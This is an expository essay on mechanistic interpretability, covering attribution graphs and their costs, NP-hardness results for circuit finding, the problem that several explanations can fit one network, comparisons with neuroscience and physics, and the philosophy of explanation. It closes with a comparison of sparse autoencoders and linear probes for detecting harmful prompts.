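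The California swap is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. The rest of the evidence is less exact. The researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of setting them to zero, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues add that the method nearly guarantees some of the direct effects, so the informative results are further along the path and in the model's answer.

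### What a graph costs and what it leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues write that an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt took an hour and a half, each satisfying account would take about six hours on average, including the unsuccessful attempts.

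Training the replacement is expensive, but researchers do it only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a replacement with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip. At $3 an hour, that is about $11,500. If a researcher paid $60 an hour spends an hour and a half on each graph, their pay would exceed the training cost after about 130 graphs.

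Even after training, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the tokens easiest to predict. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement's average reconstruction error was 21.7%. The error nodes correct for the difference on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them.

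Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of such errors. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains, the completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score counts only paths that run from the prompt to the output entirely through features. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

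The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the influence at each step came from errors, the share not from errors would fall to 64% after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders help by making paths shorter. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. But the shorter path may leave out steps that the original model takes.

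Pruning also removes information. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one graph, for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, at four levels of pruning:

| Nodes kept | Completeness | Gain per added node, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 58% | – |
| 55 | 70% | 0.43 |
| 137 | 83% | 0.16 |
| 236 | 87% | 0.04 |

In this example, returns fall quickly. Going from 137 nodes to 236 gives the reader 99 more to interpret but raises the score by only 4 percentage points. The added nodes could still include something important, since the score measures influence on one output and not how much the reader learns.

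For some prompts, adding more nodes wouldn't fix the graph. In one example, a request for malware was written in scrambled text, and almost all the nodes on that text were error nodes. Ordinary graphs also show only active features, but inactive ones can matter. For example, familiar names suppress Claude's features for being unable to answer. To find these suppressed features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

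Another problem is that the graphs take attention as given. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that it copied the letter from the correct option but not how it found that option. One solution is to trace which pairs of features make one position attend to another, but with 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 pairs for every two positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs in this way.

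### From one prompt to general behaviour

A graph explains one output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that they show a mechanism operating in certain cases but not how often the model uses it. In one study, Claude had to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

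Features that are too specific also make it hard to combine graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary may therefore explain a single prompt more precisely while making it harder to see that two prompts use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the replacement model and the original model respond to the same small change. The responses were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, and the largest dictionaries seemed to do slightly worse.

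Addition is the best example of a more general account because researchers can test every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the rough size of the answer, while others compute its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Later features combine the two results into 95. When the researchers looked only at features active on sums, most of the connections made sense across the whole set.

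Even with addition, researchers mislabeled features when they relied on ordinary examples of text. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected numbers ending in 6 and 9. They could correct this by plotting the feature's activity over every possible sum, but nobody can make an equivalent plot for a feature related to refusing requests.

### Automating the graphs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of open models. Researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. Since then, researchers have cut several of the costs.

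Changing the model can make its graphs simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that removes most of GPT-2's attention connections. Researchers then needed 16.1 times fewer links between positions than in the ordinary model to account for 90% of the influence that passes through attention. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

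Language models can now do the grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini short descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to sort the features into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 features. In Gemma 2 2B's graphs for 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found the intermediate state or country 97 times. In two of the other three cases, it missed features for the state or country that were present, and in the third the pruned graph contained no such features.

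Patel and colleagues also tested the groups by giving a language model a group's description and asking which of ten features belonged to it. With groups of roughly similar size, it was right 81% of the time for automatic groups and 67% for groups made by people. But the automatic method ignores how features connect, while a person can use the rest of the graph to decide what a feature is doing. The method's labels were also too coarse to show how the model under study does arithmetic.

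*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does use the connections. Over many prompts, it measures which words in the prompt drive each neuron and which possible outputs the neuron promotes, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Language models describe the groups and score the descriptions. The system recovered the known steps for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B. It also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that makes the model give harmful medical advice, and changing those groups affected the advice. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

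Low prices also make it practical to search for mechanisms nobody has guessed at. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. At one to two hours per graph, people would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The researchers had another model choose ten graphs for people to read, and two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed a highway's route with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. The savings are in proposing explanations, which people or agents still have to test.

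Longer texts remain difficult. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its method would have to improve to handle the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning. By June 2026, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* had produced graphs of conversations with up to six turns. The graphs cover more text by using larger parts, with features that describe whole turns instead of single tokens.

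### Whether finding circuits is intrinsically hard

Better software may not be enough if the search itself is too hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of a network, assuming that researchers can see and change everything in it. They define two problems for networks made of ordinary ReLU layers:

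- **Minimum locally sufficient circuit:** is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input?
- **Minimum globally sufficient circuit:** is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on every possible input?

Both problems are NP-hard. This means no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This limit applies to people as well as machines.

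The proof uses the well-known hard problem of finding k people in a group who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn any such problem into a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons only if the group contains k such people. When k is 4, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast method for finding the smallest circuits could therefore solve these problems quickly too.

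Finding a circuit can still be hard when the search is limited to small ones. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20. Adolfi and colleagues prove, under another standard assumption, that no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case, even when the weights are also small. They also prove that finding approximately the smallest circuit is intractable in the worst case.

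The local problem is easy if the goal is only a sufficient circuit from which no single neuron can be removed. Someone can start with the whole network, remove one neuron at a time, and put it back if the output changes, repeating this until no more can be removed. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most about 500,000 runs, and usually far fewer. The resulting circuit may not be the smallest. If a network can reach an answer by a route of 5 neurons or a separate route of 50, removing one of the 5 first can leave the route of 50 as the result.

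The same procedure is much harder for the global problem, because each removal requires checking every possible input. A network with 100 yes-or-no input variables has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Attribution graphs avoid this by explaining one prompt at a time and not trying to find the smallest circuit. The computation needed to build a graph grows only in proportion to the number of active features.

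Worst-case results also may not apply to the networks people train. The proof relies on networks that can encode any puzzle, including the hardest, but training may produce networks whose structure makes circuits easier to find. Scheduling is NP-hard in general, yet software often solves large scheduling problems because real schedules are rarely built to be difficult. Developers can also train networks in ways that make circuits easier to find, as with Gao's weight-sparse models. But nobody has proved that ordinary language models are among the easy cases, so a method that worked on many circuits could still fail badly on the next.

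### When several explanations fit

A successful search may still find more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

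Some of these circuits may not be what the intact network relies on, so Méloux and colleagues also started from possible methods and looked for them inside the running network. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. The researchers changed the neurons supposed to represent each step and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that method. Both methods passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements.

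Dividing a network into more parts can increase the number of possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of circuit explanations grew from 38 to 910,000. More than one explanation remained even when only the sparsest were kept. Explaining more behaviour reduced the number, because networks trained to do several tasks at once had fewer explanations, though the decrease stopped at about four tasks.

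Language models show a similar pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained autoencoders find different individual features, although the features occupy similar regions of the activations. It also notes that a circuit's overall method can stay the same during training while the components that carry it out change. A coarser description may therefore be easier to reproduce than a detailed one.

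More precise tests can rule out rival explanations that agree on easier tests. Drori used sentences with two names of the same gender to do this for his pronoun circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but predict the same results, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, an engineer who wants to change a model's answer needs an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of the change, and it may not matter that another explanation predicts it equally well.

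This reply is convincing when the rival explanations agree about every case the user cares about. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations always agree, but two accounts of a neural network may agree only on the inputs and changes that researchers have tried. Someone using an explanation to show that a model will never behave dangerously would have to find where rival explanations make different predictions and test the model there.

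## How trained networks differ from physical systems as objects of study

Testing rival explanations is easier in a neural network than in almost any physical system. Someone who has a network's weights can read each one exactly, record every activation, change any part and run the same input again. Copying the network is easy, so a failed experiment does no lasting damage. A meteorologist, by contrast, can't measure every parcel of air, or rerun the day of a storm with a warmer sea to see whether the storm still forms.

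A system that is easy to experiment on can still be hard to understand, because an exact record of it can be far too detailed for anyone to follow. Whether people can explain the system from that record depends partly on how the system came about and on whether they can safely ignore its small details.

### What full access saves

In the note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah concluded that his work was much easier than neuroscience. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons, the recordings are noisy, and they lose access to a neuron when they remove the probe or the animal dies. Olah's group can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images and can later return to the same neurons. Neuroscientists who study the same species also work with different brains, whereas different groups can study the same artificial network and build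 on each other's findings. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars.

Networks also make it easier to separate cause from correlation. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs' heads might detect the whole head, only an ear, or a watermark that happens to appear in many dog pictures. To find out which, researchers can start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it to make the neuron respond more strongly. If a complete head appears, with eyes and ears in the right places, the neuron probably detects the whole head. Researchers can then intervene on the neurons themselves. Olah mentions experiments that removed trees from a network's pictures by switching off neurons, and others that left a game-playing agent unable to detect one kind of enemy without harming its other skills.

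Even mapping the connections in a brain is a large project. As Jain and Lichtman explain in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), tracing a neuron's fibres means telling them apart from others beside, just above and just below them. The FlyWire project's map of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 139,000 neurons. Software did most of the tracing, and people then spent more than 30 person-years correcting it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which is more than ten for every person on Earth, as the physicist Sean Carroll points out in *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*. GPT-2 XL has more than twice as many neurons as the fly's brain, but anyone can download all its weights in a file of about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

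A wiring map also contains less information than a network's weights. It shows mainly which neurons connect, and *Visualizing Weights* notes that neuroscientists would still need to learn whether each connection excites or inhibits, and by how much. They can sometimes infer this indirectly. For the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways, researchers built a model from the known connections among 64 cell types, then adjusted the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses until the model could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies. But the researchers already knew what task these pathways perform.

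One advantage Olah lists has shrunk since he wrote. Image classifiers such as InceptionV1 reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, so he counted only about 1,000 distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early layers, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. His group could look at every one of those 1,000. Language models also reuse weights, at every position in a text, but they have far too many neurons for anyone to look at them all.

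Researchers with access to a model may still lack access to other things that affect its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability explains a single model, while people mostly use systems that combine a model with tools, repeated sampling or other models. An agent that searches the web may find different pages tomorrow, so repeating its run exactly requires a record of everything it received from outside. Groups of agents may also behave in ways that nobody could predict by studying one of them.

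### Reading a program that nobody wrote

Olah's comparison between networks and compiled software helps explain why access to the weights is so valuable. Nobody can understand a language model by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts that are only ten tokens long. Ordinary programs often have too many possible inputs as well, but people can still work out what a program does by reading its code, which is finite. Olah hopes to use a network's weights in the same way.

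The comparison is weaker for how the code is organized. Programmers usually divide a program into functions and keep each variable in its own place in memory, partly because this makes the program easier for people to think about. Olah considers the variables more important, because a program without separate variables in memory would be much harder to understand than one written as a single giant function. No programmer chose a network's layout to make it easy to read. Operations such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

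### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data would be enough to understand a system. They used the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording simulated the start of three video games, recorded every transistor, and analyzed the data as if they had come from a brain.

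Engineers already know what a correct explanation of the chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. An instruction might add two numbers held in registers, which are small storage locations inside the chip. The circuit that adds them is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

| Method | Result | Why it fell short |
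|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, and none needed another 1,565 | Transistors perform simple operations such as addition and don't specialize in a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed tuned to brightness | None of the five examples shown was directly related to brightness |
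| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | In one game, the analysis missed an influence that engineers know exists |
| Summarize all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | The patterns did not explain how the chip processes information |

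The results of removing transistors were the easiest to misinterpret. Removing any one of 385 transistors stopped some games from working but not others, because the games used the chip's general-purpose parts differently. It would have been a mistake to conclude that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake if they ablated a neuron, saw a model stop lying, and called that neuron a deception neuron.

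Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come close to this by choosing their prompts, as Anthropic's researchers did when they studied how Claude adds. They can also follow a part's effects through the weights, while most of the methods in Jonas and Kording's study used only recordings of activity. So the study is good evidence that complete data aren't enough for understanding, but weak evidence that current interpretability methods would fail on the same chip.

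Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, since they are more like brains than a chip is. Researchers can check whether an intervention on a trained network has the effect they predicted, but they have no engineer's diagram to compare with their account of the mechanism.

### A short recipe with a long result

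Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason why a readable diagram of a trained network may not exist. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and Lillicrap and Kording understand this code well enough to teach it and adapt it to new problems. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and they suspect that nobody will find an equally short account of what those weights do.

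Lillicrap and Kording use two games to illustrate how much a short description can leave out. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. In Go, any short list of rules omits a lot that would still improve a player's moves, which is why books of advice have never captured the whole game. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognizing objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, for example, and children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could derive this from a general principle, so a network has to learn it from data and store it somewhere. They add that engineers had been unable to compress image classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection much below 100,000 adjustable numbers.

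The argument is stronger for facts than for procedures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an effect called grokking, in which a network seems for a long time to only memorize its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. The network usually becomes simpler as this happens, by measures such as description length. Training can therefore replace a long list of memorized examples with a short method when the data allow it.

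Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn instead of what their connections do afterwards. This is good advice for training a better network, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a particular model has a hidden aim, because the same training procedure can produce different mechanisms from different data or random starting points. The procedure also has a short description only if that description excludes the training data.

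### Designed, grown or both

A network is only partly designed, because people set up the training but training finds the algorithm. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that nobody can directly write a program to classify images, but people can write a network that creates one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that networks are grown, not built. Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that Josh Batson of Anthropic makes the same comparison.

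A bridge is fully designed, in that an engineer decides what load each beam should carry and can give a reason for its thickness. If a beam cracks, an inspector can compare it with the plans. An ordinary program's plans are its source code, and even when the source is lost, the compiled version still follows an organization that somebody once had in mind. By contrast, greyhound breeders chose fast dogs and got faster ones without knowing which genes had changed or what those genes did to the muscles.

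Network developers, like breeders, select for results without specifying the mechanism, but they have much more control over the process. Training calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, instead of relying on chance mutations. Developers can save the network at any stage and later retrain it from that point with one thing changed. They can also make the network easier to interpret, for example by forcing most weights to zero. Even if no designer can explain a neuron's purpose, researchers can observe how it develops during training.

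Trained networks are partly designed and partly grown. The design specifies that a transformer has attention heads and how each head combines numbers, so nobody has to discover this. But researchers have to infer what a particular head is for, because that develops during training, and the head may not have a single purpose.

### Why a gas has a short description

The microprocessor has a useful coarse description because its designers built it in modules. Many natural systems also have one, though nobody designed them. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, yet an engineer can calculate its pressure from a few numbers:

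$$PV = nRT$$

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls of the container. Some hit harder than others, but these random differences largely cancel. For N molecules, the pressure typically varies by about 1/√N of its total, which for a litre of air is less than one part in 100 billion.

The cancelling works because the molecules are interchangeable, so swapping two oxygen molecules leaves the pressure unchanged, and because their past motion soon stops mattering. Lillicrap and Kording point out that neither is true of brain cells, each of which may be unique and carry traces of learning from long ago. The same objection applies to trained networks, where swapping the outgoing weights of two neurons could ruin the network's answers.

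A system has a separation of scales when its fine details have little effect on the coarse behaviour scientists care about. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to find such a separation in networks by adapting renormalisation techniques from physics. A physicist averages over the finest details of a system, describes what remains in terms of larger parts, and repeats the process. Each step changes the strengths of the interactions. An interaction that halves at each step is about a thousandth as strong after ten steps, so the physicist can drop it, but one that doubles is about a thousand times as strong and has to stay in the description.

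A physicist who simplifies a system by averaging has to know which parts to average together. In a gas or a magnet, these are usually neighbours in space. In a language model, "neighbours" could mean adjacent words, similar activations or related subjects in the training data. Greenspan and colleagues think researchers will have to discover the right scale, which may combine several of these. One candidate is length of text, since a model has to track topic and mood over many sentences but grammar over only a few words. Averaging along the wrong scale could produce a description more complicated than the original.

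Greenspan and colleagues also distinguish the finest detail that a network has learned from the finest detail that a tool is set to show. Larger sparse autoencoders can keep splitting features even when the network doesn't treat the parts separately in any way that matters. Ideally, researchers would stop splitting at the finest detail the network has learned. That point is hard to find with the sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-4, because their error fell smoothly as they grew. Greenspan and colleagues offer a research agenda, not a working method, and they don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense.

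### Laws about averages

Networks obey some simple laws at a coarse level. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not lack of access, and that regular patterns appear when researchers measure aggregates instead of single weights. The best-known pattern is that a model's loss on new data falls as a power law with its size, the amount of training data and the computing used to train it.

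Another law concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around a network's current weights. Suppose the loss near its minimum is a parabola with curvature c, and training takes steps of size η. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by

$$1 - \eta c$$

If η is 0.1 and c is 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. If c is 25, the factor is −1.5 and each step ends up further away. The boundary between the two cases is c = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train typical networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays there. They can predict this plateau without knowing what any individual neuron does.

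Theorists also study networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where they can describe the neurons statistically, as physicists do with molecules. The result depends on how they scale the weights. In what Simon and colleagues call the lazy regime, the mathematics is simplest, but the network's internal features barely change during training, so the simplification removes the learned features that interpretability researchers want to explain. In the rich regime, features develop and groups of neurons specialize in different parts of the task. A statistical description then has to track what each group does, which is harder than describing a gas of identical molecules.

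Even a complete theory of this kind might not answer the questions people ask about a particular model. Someone inflating a tyre needs to know the pressure, not the path of each molecule, but someone checking a model for deception needs to know what it does in particular situations, which its average loss doesn't show. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and add a psychology of models to cover models' goals and personalities. They hope their theory will show when the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features are directions in the activations.

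### Deciding what counts as noise

Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author of Greenspan's paper, argues in *Dmitry's Koan* (2025) that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. At the coarse extreme, a table of common three- and four-word sequences accounts for almost all the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model, but nobody would call the table an explanation of Llama. At the other extreme, an exact explanation would have to include every accident of training. These accidents come from errors in the data, the random choice of examples and starting weights, and the network's imperfect approximations of smooth functions.

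Memorization makes the right level of detail harder to choose. If a network needs only 10% of its weights for general methods, training can use the rest to store individual examples. Each stored example slightly improves the loss on the training data, so an explanation of everything useful would have to cover all of them. Testing on new data doesn't fully solve this. If a few dozen web pages repeat the same line from an obscure story, a circuit that memorizes the line may help on the test data as well.

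Vaintrob proposes making the network slightly worse in a controlled way and checking which findings still hold. Starting from the trained weights, researchers would alternate training steps with random disturbances until they reached a nearby network with a chosen, higher loss. Details that take a lot of information to store but barely reduce the loss should disappear first, leaving the more general mechanisms. He compares this to raising the temperature in a physics experiment, where enough heat separates particles that are normally bound together. An explanation that still held in the degraded network would be more likely to describe a general mechanism.

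This is a practical test for a separation of scales, but it relies on average loss, so it could remove a rare and dangerous behaviour along with the memorized quotations. A commenter also worried about abilities that appear only when a model reaches a critical size, for which loss would be a less natural measure. Vaintrob himself expects researchers to find better measures than loss in many cases.

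### Whether the explanation is already inside

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the right precision depends on what an explanation is for, but they don't think an explanation is just a convenient summary. They think a network that handles new cases well must have learned real structure in its training data, and that its internal steps already form an explanation of its answers, which the researcher's job is to extract.

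Researchers can test precisely whether an explanation of a trained network is faithful by checking that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. For example, if someone says that a model multiplies two numbers by adding partial products, researchers should be able to find those partial products in the model's activations.

But a list of every calculation in the network would meet this standard and still be useless to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism, though they don't argue that it is true. The weak form is that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of systems like these, and the strong form is that they can understand all of it. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people couldn't grasp even with good explanations, plenty of time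 and tools.

Even if the conjecture is true, an explanation can be hard to find in practice. Engineering students learn how the microprocessor works, but Jonas and Kording couldn't extract that explanation from complete data with the standard methods of neuroscience.

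## When more detail makes an explanation more useful

Students who learn how a microprocessor adds two numbers usually stop at logic gates or transistors. Philosophers of science disagree about whether leaving out the physics of silicon makes the explanation worse. The same question arises for neural networks, because researchers can nearly always describe smaller parts than they have so far.

### Which details count

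The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* introduces the dispute over detail with the example of the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley's original model describes channels in a nerve cell's membrane opening and closing, but doesn't specify the molecular mechanism that moves them. The philosopher Carl Craver concluded that the model was only a "mechanism sketch". Critics took him to mean that more detail is always better, and replied that leaving detail out can improve an explanation or at least do no harm.

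Craver denies holding that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He and David Kaplan argued in 2020 that only relevant details count. Siegel and Craver (2023) restate the position in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. An explanation of how a system works has to reveal something about its parts, but it doesn't have to describe all of them, and describing more doesn't automatically improve it. A detail is relevant if changing it would change the thing being explained.

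Craver and Kaplan treat the thing being explained as a contrast, such as why a language model refused a request instead of answering it. Framing it this way greatly affects how much detail an explanation of a network needs. Changing almost any weight slightly shifts the exact probability of the next word, so almost every weight is relevant to explaining that probability. Far fewer weights would turn a refusal into an answer if changed, so fewer are relevant to explaining why the model refused instead of answering.

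Deciding where to stop adding detail is still hard. Quantum events make some difference to nearly everything, yet biologists leave them out. The philosopher James Woodward points out that a coarse variable can "screen off" finer ones, meaning that once you know the coarse variable, the finer ones make little or no further difference. Researchers could test for this in a network. Suppose a hundred features all push activations along one direction, and the model refuses 95% of the time when the reading on that direction is high, whichever features produced it. The direction is then enough to predict refusals. If the refusal rate instead varied from 60% to 99% depending on which features produced the reading, the features would still matter.

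Some defenders of abstraction go further and argue that detail can make an explanation worse. Elliott Sober argued that lower-level detail can always be added, because at worst it "explains too much". But each carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking accounts for most cases caused by any of them, so people who want to prevent the disease target smoking. Michael Strevens would leave out of the explanation of a broken window everything that affected how it broke but not whether it broke. Boone and Piccinini, in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves details out, because identifying what produces a general phenomenon requires some abstraction.

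Much of the disagreement disappears once people say exactly what they want to explain. Siegel and Craver describe a balloon that pops when someone heats it with a hair dryer. The gas law explains why it popped, since less heat would have meant less expansion. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that expansion more exactly. Similarly, a steering vector can explain why a model started refusing requests after researchers changed its activations, but not how the model recognizes a harmful request.

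Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this reasoning to the search for a network's "true" features. They see no reason to assume that a network has only one correct division into parts. If they are right, a dictionary with one feature for San Francisco and another with eleven could both be correct, and which is better would depend on the purpose.

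### Accuracy against simplicity

Usefulness is only one way to judge an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect criteria from several traditions in the philosophy of science. They require an explanation to make testable predictions and to trace causes step by step. To choose among explanations that do, they give most weight to simplicity, to success on new cases, and to whether the explanation is "hard to vary", meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever happens. They express this last criterion with a score:

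$$h(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

The first term measures how probable the explanation E makes the observed data, and k(E) measures E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it raises the score.

Suppose an explanation predicts 1,000 yes-or-no decisions by a model and assigns a probability of 90% to each decision the model actually makes. Adding a detail raises this to 95%. If accuracy and the explanation's length are both measured in bits, accuracy improves by 1,000 × log₂(0.95/0.90), or about 78 bits, so the detail is worth adding if it takes fewer than 78 bits to state. With only 100 decisions, it would have to take fewer than 8 bits.

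The result depends on how researchers measure complexity. They usually judge a sparse autoencoder's simplicity by how many features are active at once, so a larger dictionary doesn't count as more complex. But identifying one feature takes about 20 bits in a dictionary of a million features and about 25 bits in a dictionary of 34 million. With 300 active features, the larger dictionary adds about 1,500 bits to the description of each token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead of the number of active features avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

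Ayonrinde and Jaburi think existing methods do better on accuracy than on connecting findings. Circuit researchers, for example, tend to explain each task separately even when two tasks share parts of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, which measure accuracy and simplicity together, though nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models.

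### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Researchers can test usefulness more directly by giving a fine method and a coarse one the same job. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of detecting prompts from users who intend harm. The coarse method was a linear probe, which reads a single direction in the activations by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the products. The finer method used one or more sparse autoencoder features. The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The results contributed to the team's decision to cut back its autoencoder research.

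The classifiers, which all read activations from Gemma 2 9B, were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections. Some of the harmful test prompts used jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but were only requests for synonyms or for the text in capitals.

The score was the chance that a random harmful prompt would rank above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data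 closed only about half the gap.

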